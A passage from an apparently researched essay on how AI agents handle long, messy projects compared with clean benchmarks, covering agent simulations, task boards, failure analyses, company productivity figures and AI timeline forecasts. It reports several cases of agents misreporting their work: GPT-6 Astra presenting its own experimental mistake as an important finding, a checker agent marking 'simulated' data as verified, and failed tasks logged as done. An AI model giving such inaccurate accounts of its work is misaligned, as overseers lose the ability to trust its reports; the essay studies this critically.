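| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few crimes, no votes |
| All four models mixed | 3 | Crimes rose quickly, then leveled off |

The table shows one run for each town, though Akkil and colleagues report that other runs went broadly the same way. It is not a fair ranking of companies, because three of the four models were small, cheap versions, but it suggests that models given identical instructions can behave very differently over two weeks. Even in the peaceful town, the agents may not have deliberated very carefully, since 98% of their votes were in favor.

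An episode in the mixed town resembles a common failure of real projects. The agents approved a plan to create a new member, and the town hall recorded it as done, but the new member never appeared. The survivors then spent several days writing a welcome procedure and a letter about how its arrival would change everything. Their actions were consistent with one another and with the plan, but nobody checked whether the new member existed.

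The AI Village, run by the nonprofit Sage since April 2025, gives agents open-ended goals in the real world. Each agent has its own computer, and they talk in a group chat that the public can read. Their first goal was to raise money for charity, and they collected about $2,000. Later they organized a story reading in a San Francisco park, which 23 people attended, but they spent hours along the way on a contact list that didn't exist.

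Both goals took weeks, so the agents can keep returning to a goal for that long. But viewers could offer advice in the early months, and the software showed the agents the goal again each session. No human team attempted the same goals with the same tools, so it is hard to judge how well the agents did.

### Notes, task boards and handovers

An agent on a six-week project spends much of its time waiting for a receptionist to answer or a supplier to call back. In *The Agent Board*, Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026) describe a system for such work that their company, Corvic AI, sells as part of its software. Agents post tasks on a shared board. An agent that has to wait writes a note to itself on the task and stops running. When the reply arrives, another agent, the Board Keeper, wakes it, and it continues from the note without rereading its whole history.

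In a small simulation, waiting used the same resources however long it lasted, while the resources used by repeated checking grew about 165-fold. An ordinary program that watched for the event used even fewer. The Board Keeper never woke an agent by mistake, but it missed 3.6% of the events it should have passed on. At that rate, a project with 50 such waits would have an 84% chance of missing at least one event. At the clinic, a receptionist could explain the ZZ prefix and the agent would never hear about it.

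Notes worked in place of the full history only if they listed the facts the agent would need. Listing them is hard because the agent has to guess, before it stops, what will matter when it resumes. The developer who learns about group sessions in week five could use a note from week one listing every place where the program assumes one patient per appointment, but nobody had a reason to write it then.

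Records can also be false. Hunt and colleagues looked at 16 real tasks that one agent had handed to another. Three failed, but the board listed them as done. Sixteen tasks are too few to estimate a rate, but an agent that trusts such a board would build on work that doesn't exist, as the agents in the mixed town did.

To find where such errors come from, Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs back to the first error that led to each failure. The runs came from public collections and were mostly by teams of agents answering research questions. The typical first error occurred only 18% of the way through the run. Most of these errors were invented facts or bad decisions, often made despite adequate information, and they usually corrupted a plan or a belief.

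The median error comes 18% of the way through a run, which is hard to reconcile with a constant failure rate. If every moment were equally risky, the median would be that early only if agents succeeded about 2% of the time. But errors may also look early because agents that have gone wrong often repeat themselves, which makes the run longer.

In 72% of the failed runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run ended, but usually no agent acted on it. In one run, an agent acting as a checker noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next step but kept the underlying false belief.

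These figures overstate how helpless agents are, because the study included only failed runs, and a run in which an agent noticed and fixed its mistake would probably have succeeded. The runs were also short, came from older systems, and took place in settings where agents could do little lasting damage. A language model labeled the runs, and the first error it identified was within one step of the one humans identified in 59% of the cases that Wang and colleagues could compare.

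The study is more useful for judging which remedies could work. Software can save an agent's state regularly and return to an earlier version after a failure. Wang and colleagues estimate that this would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated the mistake. Returning to a saved state can also cause harm if the agent repeats an action it can't undo, such as texting 9,000 patients.

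Wang and colleagues estimate that a separate checker that read the evidence the agents ignored might have helped in 74% of the runs. Requiring a source for every stored fact was the most direct remedy more often than any other safeguard. They didn't rerun the agents with these safeguards, so these are only judgments about what might have happened.

It would be easy to record the source of each claim in the clinic's notes. If an agent writes in week one that ZZ is corrupted data, every agent that takes over will probably treat it as fact. If it has to write "ZZ is corrupted data (my guess, I haven't asked anyone)", the next agent has a reason to check. Hunt and colleagues keep their board in ordinary language so that people can read it too. With notes like that, a receptionist who happened to look could correct the entry before anyone deleted the prefix.

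## How do agents perform on real work?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all use agents in their own research and have published some figures on how well the agents perform. This work includes the vague requests and half-broken systems that benchmark designers remove. It still suits agents better than most work does, because much of it is programming and the people instructing them know the models well.

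### OpenAI's record of delegated tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which appeared on November 18, estimates how often agents complete the tasks that researchers give them without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these success rates:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
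| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work seems to matter more than its length. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. An agent monitoring a training run has error messages and performance curves to go by, while inference code has to be fast and correct and fit into a large existing system. The monitoring tasks may also have been shorter.

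Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, treats the 25% as a 75% failure rate. That is too harsh, because the 75% includes any tasks that agents finished with help. In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved an intervention. If that was still true in October, agents completed 35% of such tasks alone and more than 70% with or without help. The share of successes that involved help has probably fallen as agents have improved, and an intervention could range from a one-line correction to an hour of debugging.

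According to the September report, OpenAI got its figures by having an AI agent review the researchers' sessions and judge whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI then grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. It updated the method for the November comparison, so some details may differ.

Each of these steps can distort the result. In METR's earlier suite, a fifth of the estimated human times were wrong by more than a factor of four, enough to move a task up or down by two of OpenAI's length bands. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably overstates the agents' success rate, since they tend to do worse on work that is hard to check. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, 60 have a clear outcome, and agents complete 30 of those. If the agents complete only 8 of the other 40, their true success rate is 38%, but OpenAI's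 method would give 50%.

### When researchers change what they delegate

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents between March and October. That change alone could produce a rise as large as the one in the table. Suppose that in both months, agents succeed at 79% of tasks like monitoring and 25% of tasks like inference code. If researchers assign only the harder kind in March, but the easier kind makes up 39% of what they assign in October, the overall success rate rises from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

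The figures may also understate how much agents have improved. According to the September report, researchers were delegating more long tasks and more high-level ones. Grouping tasks by length corrects for the longer tasks but not for the higher-level ones.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave every participant the same task, so differences in task choice can't explain its results. In this pilot study, METR randomly assigned participants to either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of their own active time to make a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that the newer model is more useful. However, a script's running time is about as easy to check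 as anything in AI research, so the pilot is weak evidence about messier work.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Hypothetical questions like this are a poor guide to what agents are worth. METR (2026) gave little weight to a survey of Anthropic's staff in May, citing its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, as well as earlier evidence that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

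The interviews at OpenAI are more informative about agents' judgment. Researchers complained about "AI slop" and said agents had poor research judgment. They credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key pretraining insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. This suggests that agents are beginning to contribute ideas as well as code, although high-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents wrote in August.

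### Three companies, three measures

Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the company's code changes. Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Anthropic's figures sound more dramatic, with Claude leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI.

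| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | 46% and 35% | About 12% | 26% |
| Share of what? | Delegated tasks in two length bands | Code changes | AI research and development, weighted by human working time |
| What counts? | The agent succeeds without intervention | Nobody has to steer or contribute | Claude does most of the task from a broad prompt, under supervision |

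One of Anthropic's examples shows how much the definitions matter. Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken data pipeline, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Anthropic would probably count this as work that Claude led. OpenAI might count the engineer's answer as an intervention, and Google DeepMind might count the repair as a change that a person steered.

The measures also divide by different totals. If a team delegates only the easiest tenth of its work and the agents complete all of it, their success rate on delegated tasks is 100%, but they have done only 10% of the work. Anthropic's figure can therefore rise quickly just because staff start delegating things that Claude could already do. It also relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Google DeepMind's figure gives a one-line correction the same weight as a change that took a week. The figures can still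 be useful, but a ranking of the three companies based on them would mostly reflect differences in how the figures are defined.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how fast Anthropic's models are improving and how much of that is due to AI. It is based on more than eleven weeks of access. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

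METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR based this on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

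Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make later growth look faster, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do.

METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic without that assistance would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the earlier rate. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

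Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the question.

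The redactions matter more because Anthropic's public and private accounts differed in tone. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2, but Anthropic added that the true figure could plausibly be higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

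METR's assessment has mixed implications for the argument about multi-week projects. Developing a model is a long, messy project with hundreds of participants, and agents seem to have made it considerably faster. But people were still running the project, and METR measured the result with well-specified tasks. Agents could therefore be greatly speeding up progress on well-specified tasks without getting much better at running projects themselves.

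### Are horizons on real work 33 times shorter?

Naam compares two 80% horizons, one estimated from OpenAI's or Google's records and one from benchmarks. To get the benchmark horizon, Naam converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the horizon that METR would be expected to measure. For matching models, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as the one estimated from OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as the one from Google's.

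Naam also compares the records with the best models available anywhere on September 1, whose 80% horizon comes out at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so those figures are about 12 minutes and 9 minutes, respectively.

The smaller ratios are more believable. If the company horizons are the same in both comparisons, ratios of 33 and 41 imply benchmark horizons of six to seven hours. METR's November results suggest a similar length, since a 50% horizon of a working week would normally mean an 80% horizon of seven to ten hours. The estimate of 26.7 hours is about three or four times too long by that standard, so the conversion from index scores probably inflates the ratios above 100 considerably.

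The company side of the comparison is also fragile. Applying METR's curve to the four percentages in OpenAI's table, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the two bands, gives these rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure for the 80% horizon is close to Naam's 12 minutes, and it supports his claim that this horizon is growing far more slowly in OpenAI's records than forecasts predict. But the 50% horizon in the same records has a doubling time of five months, not much longer than the 3.6 months for clean tasks. The two rows differ because agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which made the curve flatter.

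The 80% row is less reliable, because success was far below 80% in both bands and the curve has to extend to much shorter tasks. If agents had done worse on the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, succeeding on 30% instead of 35%, their estimated 80% horizon would have risen from 16 minutes to 36. Success rates for tasks of a few minutes would give a much firmer estimate.

Naam lists three objections from critics. One is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong measure. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall but 164 on the index's software benchmarks, so converting the overall score would overstate its horizon on software. The error is probably modest, because two points is only half the gap between GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores 162. To explain away a ratio of 33, the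 horizon would have to be overstated by about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the current rate.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This is a serious problem for the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the best model from any company with those two companies' records. It doesn't affect the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each record with the models that produced it. Anthropic's agents might still be much better at real work, but its published figures don't allow a similar calculation.

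The objection about impossible tasks is the strongest of the three. Researchers sometimes ask for things nobody could do, such as fixing a fault on a machine the agent can't access or finding an effect that doesn't exist. If a fifth of their requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed at only 80%. METR tries to keep such tasks out of its suite, but a company's records include them.

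If 15% of the tasks in OpenAI's table were impossible, fitting the curve to the remaining tasks would raise the 80% horizon in October from 16 minutes to 34, and the 50% horizon from 2.2 hours to 3.5. A clean-task horizon of 40 hours would then be 11 times as long as the 50% horizon on real work, instead of 18 times. Impossible tasks could explain a good part of the gap but probably not all of it. To estimate how many tasks are impossible, OpenAI could give a sample of the failed ones to experienced researchers and see how many they complete.

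The two kinds of horizon may also measure different people's time. METR counts how long a task takes an outsider who has never seen the project, whereas OpenAI's estimates may describe one of its own researchers. On small jobs in METR's code, outsiders needed about 80 minutes more than maintainers. If that applies here, Naam's 12 minutes becomes about an hour and a half of an outsider's time, and the ratio of 33 drops to about 4. At a 50% success rate, where tasks are longer, the ratio drops only from 18 to 11.

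But this correction also makes agents' progress look slower. With 80 minutes added to both 50% horizons in the table, the horizon grows from 131 to 213 minutes instead of from 51 to 133, and the doubling time is about ten months instead of five. The correction is the strongest objection to Naam's claim about the size of the gap, but it strengthens the claim that the gap is widening. Both claims remain uncertain because OpenAI's record covers only seven months and researchers may have changed what they delegated during that time.

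### Epoch AI tries to automate its own jobs

Epoch AI, which doesn't sell agents, has tested them on its own staff's regular work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe tasks in five categories, including graphic design and planning research projects. They graded each result against the requirements they would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely automate the task. In October, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

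Hong and colleagues explain that this doesn't mean the work is 65% automated, because the models may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone who read only the polished write-up might have believed it, so a reviewer would have had to check how the experiment worked to find the mistake.

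An agent can also get much better at meeting individual requirements while still rarely finishing whole tasks. If a task has ten requirements and an agent has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it meets all ten only about 1% of the time. At 82% per requirement, it meets all ten 14% of the time, and at 95%, about 60%. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows how an agent could improve for a long time before anyone could stop checking its work. Epoch AI has reached that point with one task, making basic charts, which it removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time. Its staff now partly automate such charts.

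Epoch AI published another round in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Benchmark results can therefore be a poor guide to how well a model does an office job, at least in this small sample of work from one organization.

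In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference could be especially harmful on a long project, because an agent that rates its draft above the alternative has little reason to revise it or ask for advice.

### Paid freelance projects

Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a benchmark that covers a much wider range of work, with 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, from architecture and video animation to data analysis. Professionals spent over 6,000 hours on the projects in total, or about 25 hours on each. Human judges compare the agent's work with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

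When the index launched, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports July 2026 rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 (16.1% according to The Decoder), 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Even the best agent therefore fell short of the professional on more than four out of five projects.

Agents' rate of improvement is more encouraging. With a slope of 1 in METR's formula, going from 2.5% to 15.8% corresponds to almost three doublings of the time horizon in about eight months, or one every 2.8 months. The 2.5% represents only about six projects, so luck could have shifted it considerably. If the first agent's true level was between three and ten projects, the doubling time would be between about two and four months. Some of the improvement also came from the newer models' better scaffolds.

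That is about as fast as progress on clean tasks, even though people judged the work as a whole and no program could score it. This is some of the best evidence that holistic scoring doesn't by itself make progress slower. But Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even very high scores would not mean that agents could take over whole professions. The agent gets a finished brief and delivers its work once, whereas a client in an ordinary freelance job would review the animation and ask for changes, such as a different ending or an updated logo.

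## How should forecasts allow for the difference?

A forecaster who has estimated how much shorter agents' horizons are on real projects than on clean tasks can turn that ratio into a delay. If both horizons double every *D* months and the level gap is *G*, then

delay = D × log₂(G)

because the project horizon has to double log₂(G) times to get where the clean-task horizon already is.

The illustrative example below starts from a 40-hour horizon on clean tasks in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months, and shows when agents would reach a working month of 167 hours at the same success rate.

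| Assumption | Calculation | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | 3.6 × log₂(167/40) | 7 months | Mid-2027 |
| Projects are 32 times behind | 3.6 × log₂(32 × 167/40) | 25 months | End of 2028 |
| Projects are 32 times behind and double only every 7 months | 7 × log₂(32 × 167/40) | 49 months | End of 2030 |

A gap of 32 is exactly five doublings, and close to the ratio of 33 that Naam calculated for OpenAI's models.

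An error in the doubling time affects a forecast much more than an error in the size of the gap, because it multiplies the whole wait. A gap of 64 instead of 32 would add one doubling, which is 3.6 months in the second row and 7 in the third. Greenblatt's estimate that horizons are two or three times shorter on company work would add only four to six months to the first row.

An impressive new model also changes these dates less than headlines suggest. If it doubled the clean-task horizon overnight, that would be 3.6 months of progress at once, and each date would be about 3.6 months earlier, provided the improvement carried over to projects at the usual rate.

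A forecast can start from OpenAI's record of delegated tasks instead of from clean tasks. The 50% horizon fitted to that record was about 2.2 hours in October 2026 and was doubling every five months. If that trend continued, the horizon would reach a working month in the spring of 2029. With 80 minutes added for an outsider's unfamiliarity, the doubling time is ten months and the date is mid-2031. Both dates come from extrapolating seven months of data over several years.

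### How the main forecasts treat the gap

The simplest forecasts extend the trend on clean tasks without adjusting for the difference between those tasks and long projects. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, kept to the long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months, which gives a time horizon of 167 hours in 2030. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, used the recent doubling time of about 3.5 months and projected six-month horizons by early 2028. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of computing budgets. Growth had not slowed by November. At the current pace, a six-month horizon would arrive in spring 2028, close to the post's projection.

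A working month may also be too long a target. Ajeya Cotra of METR suggests in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* that most software projects lasting many months are collections of tasks that take a few weeks. If so, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep a project of any size going, with some agents managing the others. Cotra doubts this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project into pieces that people could do without knowing the whole project might take two months. But it could work for many software projects, and then the date would be earlier than the table implies.

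*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. One method in the supporting timelines forecast estimated when agents would reach the top of a research benchmark, then added time for each remaining difference from real work, such as larger codebases, less feedback and several projects at once. Estimating each difference separately makes the assumptions easy to inspect, and a reader who thinks agents will need two more years to learn to work with less feedback can change that one number.

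The added times were mostly guesses, though, and forecasters who used the same framework disagreed widely. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. A list of known differences also leaves out the ones nobody has thought of. Eli Lifland, another co-author, allowed for these by using a personal median of 2030 rather than the model's December 2028. Lifland judges in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that 2030 now looks more accurate.

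The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since replaced this method with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had. The new model forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", meaning AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version of the model set a time horizon that such an AI would need. Requiring a horizon of a year or more in effect allows for the gap, because few individual coding tasks take that long. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one. At the doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months used in that update, this change alone makes the forecast six or seven months earlier.

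Another assumption matters far more. If each doubling takes *d* times as long as the one before, *n* doublings take

T = D × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

where *D* is the time for the first. Suppose agents need ten more doublings, enough to go from 40 hours to about 20 working years, and the first takes 3.6 months. If all ten take equally long, the total is 36 months. If each takes 10% less time than the last, it is 23 months, and if each takes 10% more, it is 57. The AI Futures Model applies the same idea to effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in software. According to Kwa's post for METR, changing this one parameter can move the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to choose a value with.

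That is one reason why Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In their simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20, which gives

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

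or May 2028. Uplift is a better starting point than a time horizon for anyone worried about the gap, because it already reflects the messiness of the programmers' work. It is also much harder to measure. Anthropic's employees reported an average of about 4 in April, while a METR trial found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay the result by a year.

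Kwa built a simpler model on the same foundations, with only eight parameters according to METR. It doesn't have to specify which horizon an automated coder needs, and it doesn't rely on full automation of coding or superhuman research judgment to speed up progress. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives late 2032 as the median for automating more than 99% of AI research and development, on deliberately conservative assumptions. Most of the simulations still produced 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035, so a slower forecast can still imply enormous change within a decade.

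Greenblatt instead makes separate forecasts by class of task and success rate, as he did for easily verified programming. In the April Redwood Research post, he put the chance of fully automating AI research and development by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%. Separate forecasts are probably the best method for multi-week projects, because strong results on copied programs don't automatically bring forward the forecast for the clinic. But they require more judgment, since few classes of task have a trend to extend.

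| Forecast | What would arrive | Latest date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-task trend at the November 2026 pace | 50% success on 167-hour clean tasks | Mid-2027 |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder | Medians of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland) |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers | Likely at some point in 2027 |
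| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Kwa's simpler model, February 2026 | Over 99% automation of AI research and development | Late 2032 |

These dates refer to different milestones, most of which concern AI companies. An AI company could replace its programmers while a few people still decided what to build, and agents good enough for that might still fail to satisfy the clinic's receptionists. Of these milestones, only AI that can do all white-collar work would necessarily be able to handle the clinic project.

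The medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasters are. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after October 2070.

### Why some forecasts moved to 2027

The AI Futures Project's November dates are a response to METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

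They then forecast in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, their name for AI that would make a company prefer to dismiss all its human researchers. Extending the recent growth in models' research judgment gave July or September 2027, while extending employees' own estimates of uplift gave mid-2028. The runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate had a median of February 2027. Several of these methods share the same evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent methods would be.

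In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, separates two conclusions that people drew from the assessment. He became much more confident that AI research will be automated soon, because AI was better at research and improving faster than he had realized. But he became only moderately more confident in an intelligence explosion, in which progress would keep accelerating after research is automated until AI is superintelligent.

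Davidson describes a loop in which better models supply more research labor, more labor increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The assessment was strong evidence for the first step. It was weaker evidence for the second, because a doubling of speed shows that a shortage of computing power for experiments hasn't stopped progress yet, but one still could later. For the third, Davidson found only slight evidence that research effort improves models more than he had thought. Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, he expects automated research to make it two or three times faster.

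Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks forecasters reacted too strongly. One objection that bears directly on multi-week projects is that METR's evidence concerns AI research, so it doesn't show how quickly agents that excel at AI research would become good at everything else. Someone who already expected poorly defined tasks to hold agents back has learned little from METR's assessment about whether they will.

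Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in that used for experiments. According to a model of Greenblatt's that Tadepalli used, twice the usual computing power for experiments could by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

The reported productivity gains are hard to believe as well. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that even a factor of 7 would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI's researchers said they would trade 40% of headcount for such models, which implies a factor of only about 1.3. They work at a different company, so 1.3 isn't a reliable estimate for Anthropic. But the reported gains are so far from 1.3 that a forecast shouldn't depend on either figure.

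In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also argues that a plan is bad if it fails when AI arrives in 2027, and equally bad if it fails when AI takes longer. A clinic could follow this advice by keeping its records in a form that any developer or agent can use, so that it doesn't have to predict who will do the next project.

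### How past forecasts turned out

Forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. In February, METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. By March 5, Cotra no longer thought it very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours.

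That correction may have been too large. The horizon of about 40 hours reported in November is well above Cotra's January median, but no higher than the top of her original range. At the current pace, it would take almost five months to reach 100 hours. METR's tasks changed in the meantime, so the comparison is rough.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Most members of a forecasting panel that included Todd had expected an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but AI reached it in April. Todd had predicted a score of 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the best score reached 94% in September. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes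 that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Anyone can check those results, so the growth-gap argument would allow for surprises there. Revenue fits the argument less well. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July. Customers were evidently finding many real uses for AI. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

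Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's quantitative predictions with what happened and found that progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to 75%, and in August put it at roughly 70% to 90%. They had considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later, so the scenario was never their central estimate.

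Greenblatt has been wrong in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, a 2025 Redwood Research post, he said he had thought an eight-hour horizon plausible by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours. In the same post, he judged it unlikely that agents would complete one-month tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. By the following spring, he had nearly doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028. If the current 80% horizon is seven to ten hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a month between February and April 2028, just after the date he considered too early.

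Measured gains in real work have been smaller than benchmark extrapolations suggest. The clearest evidence comes from OpenAI's and Google's internal records. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) also cites an October Ars Technica report on a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people had to review all of it.

Some of this lag comes from the measurements. METR's trials found that early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, some developers refused to take part or left out the tasks where they expected AI to help most. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the true speed-up was probably larger than the data suggest, and that the method is no longer reliable. Developers now often run several agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long any single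 task took.

This record supports using the fast trend for clean tasks and a separate forecast of slower progress for finished projects. It doesn't support lengthening every forecast by the same amount just because AI predictions have a reputation for hype.

### Is there anything to measure?

In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) objects to the idea of a rate of progress, arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals. A temperature scale has them, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20 to 30. But someone who answers six out of ten questions on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who answers four, but not 50% better.

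Measured by time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (just under five hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) added more hours than all earlier progress combined, but nobody thinks it was a greater advance than everything before it. Progress looks like a fairly straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lewis regards the two charts as essentially the same picture with different vertical axes, and sees no way to tell which axis is right.

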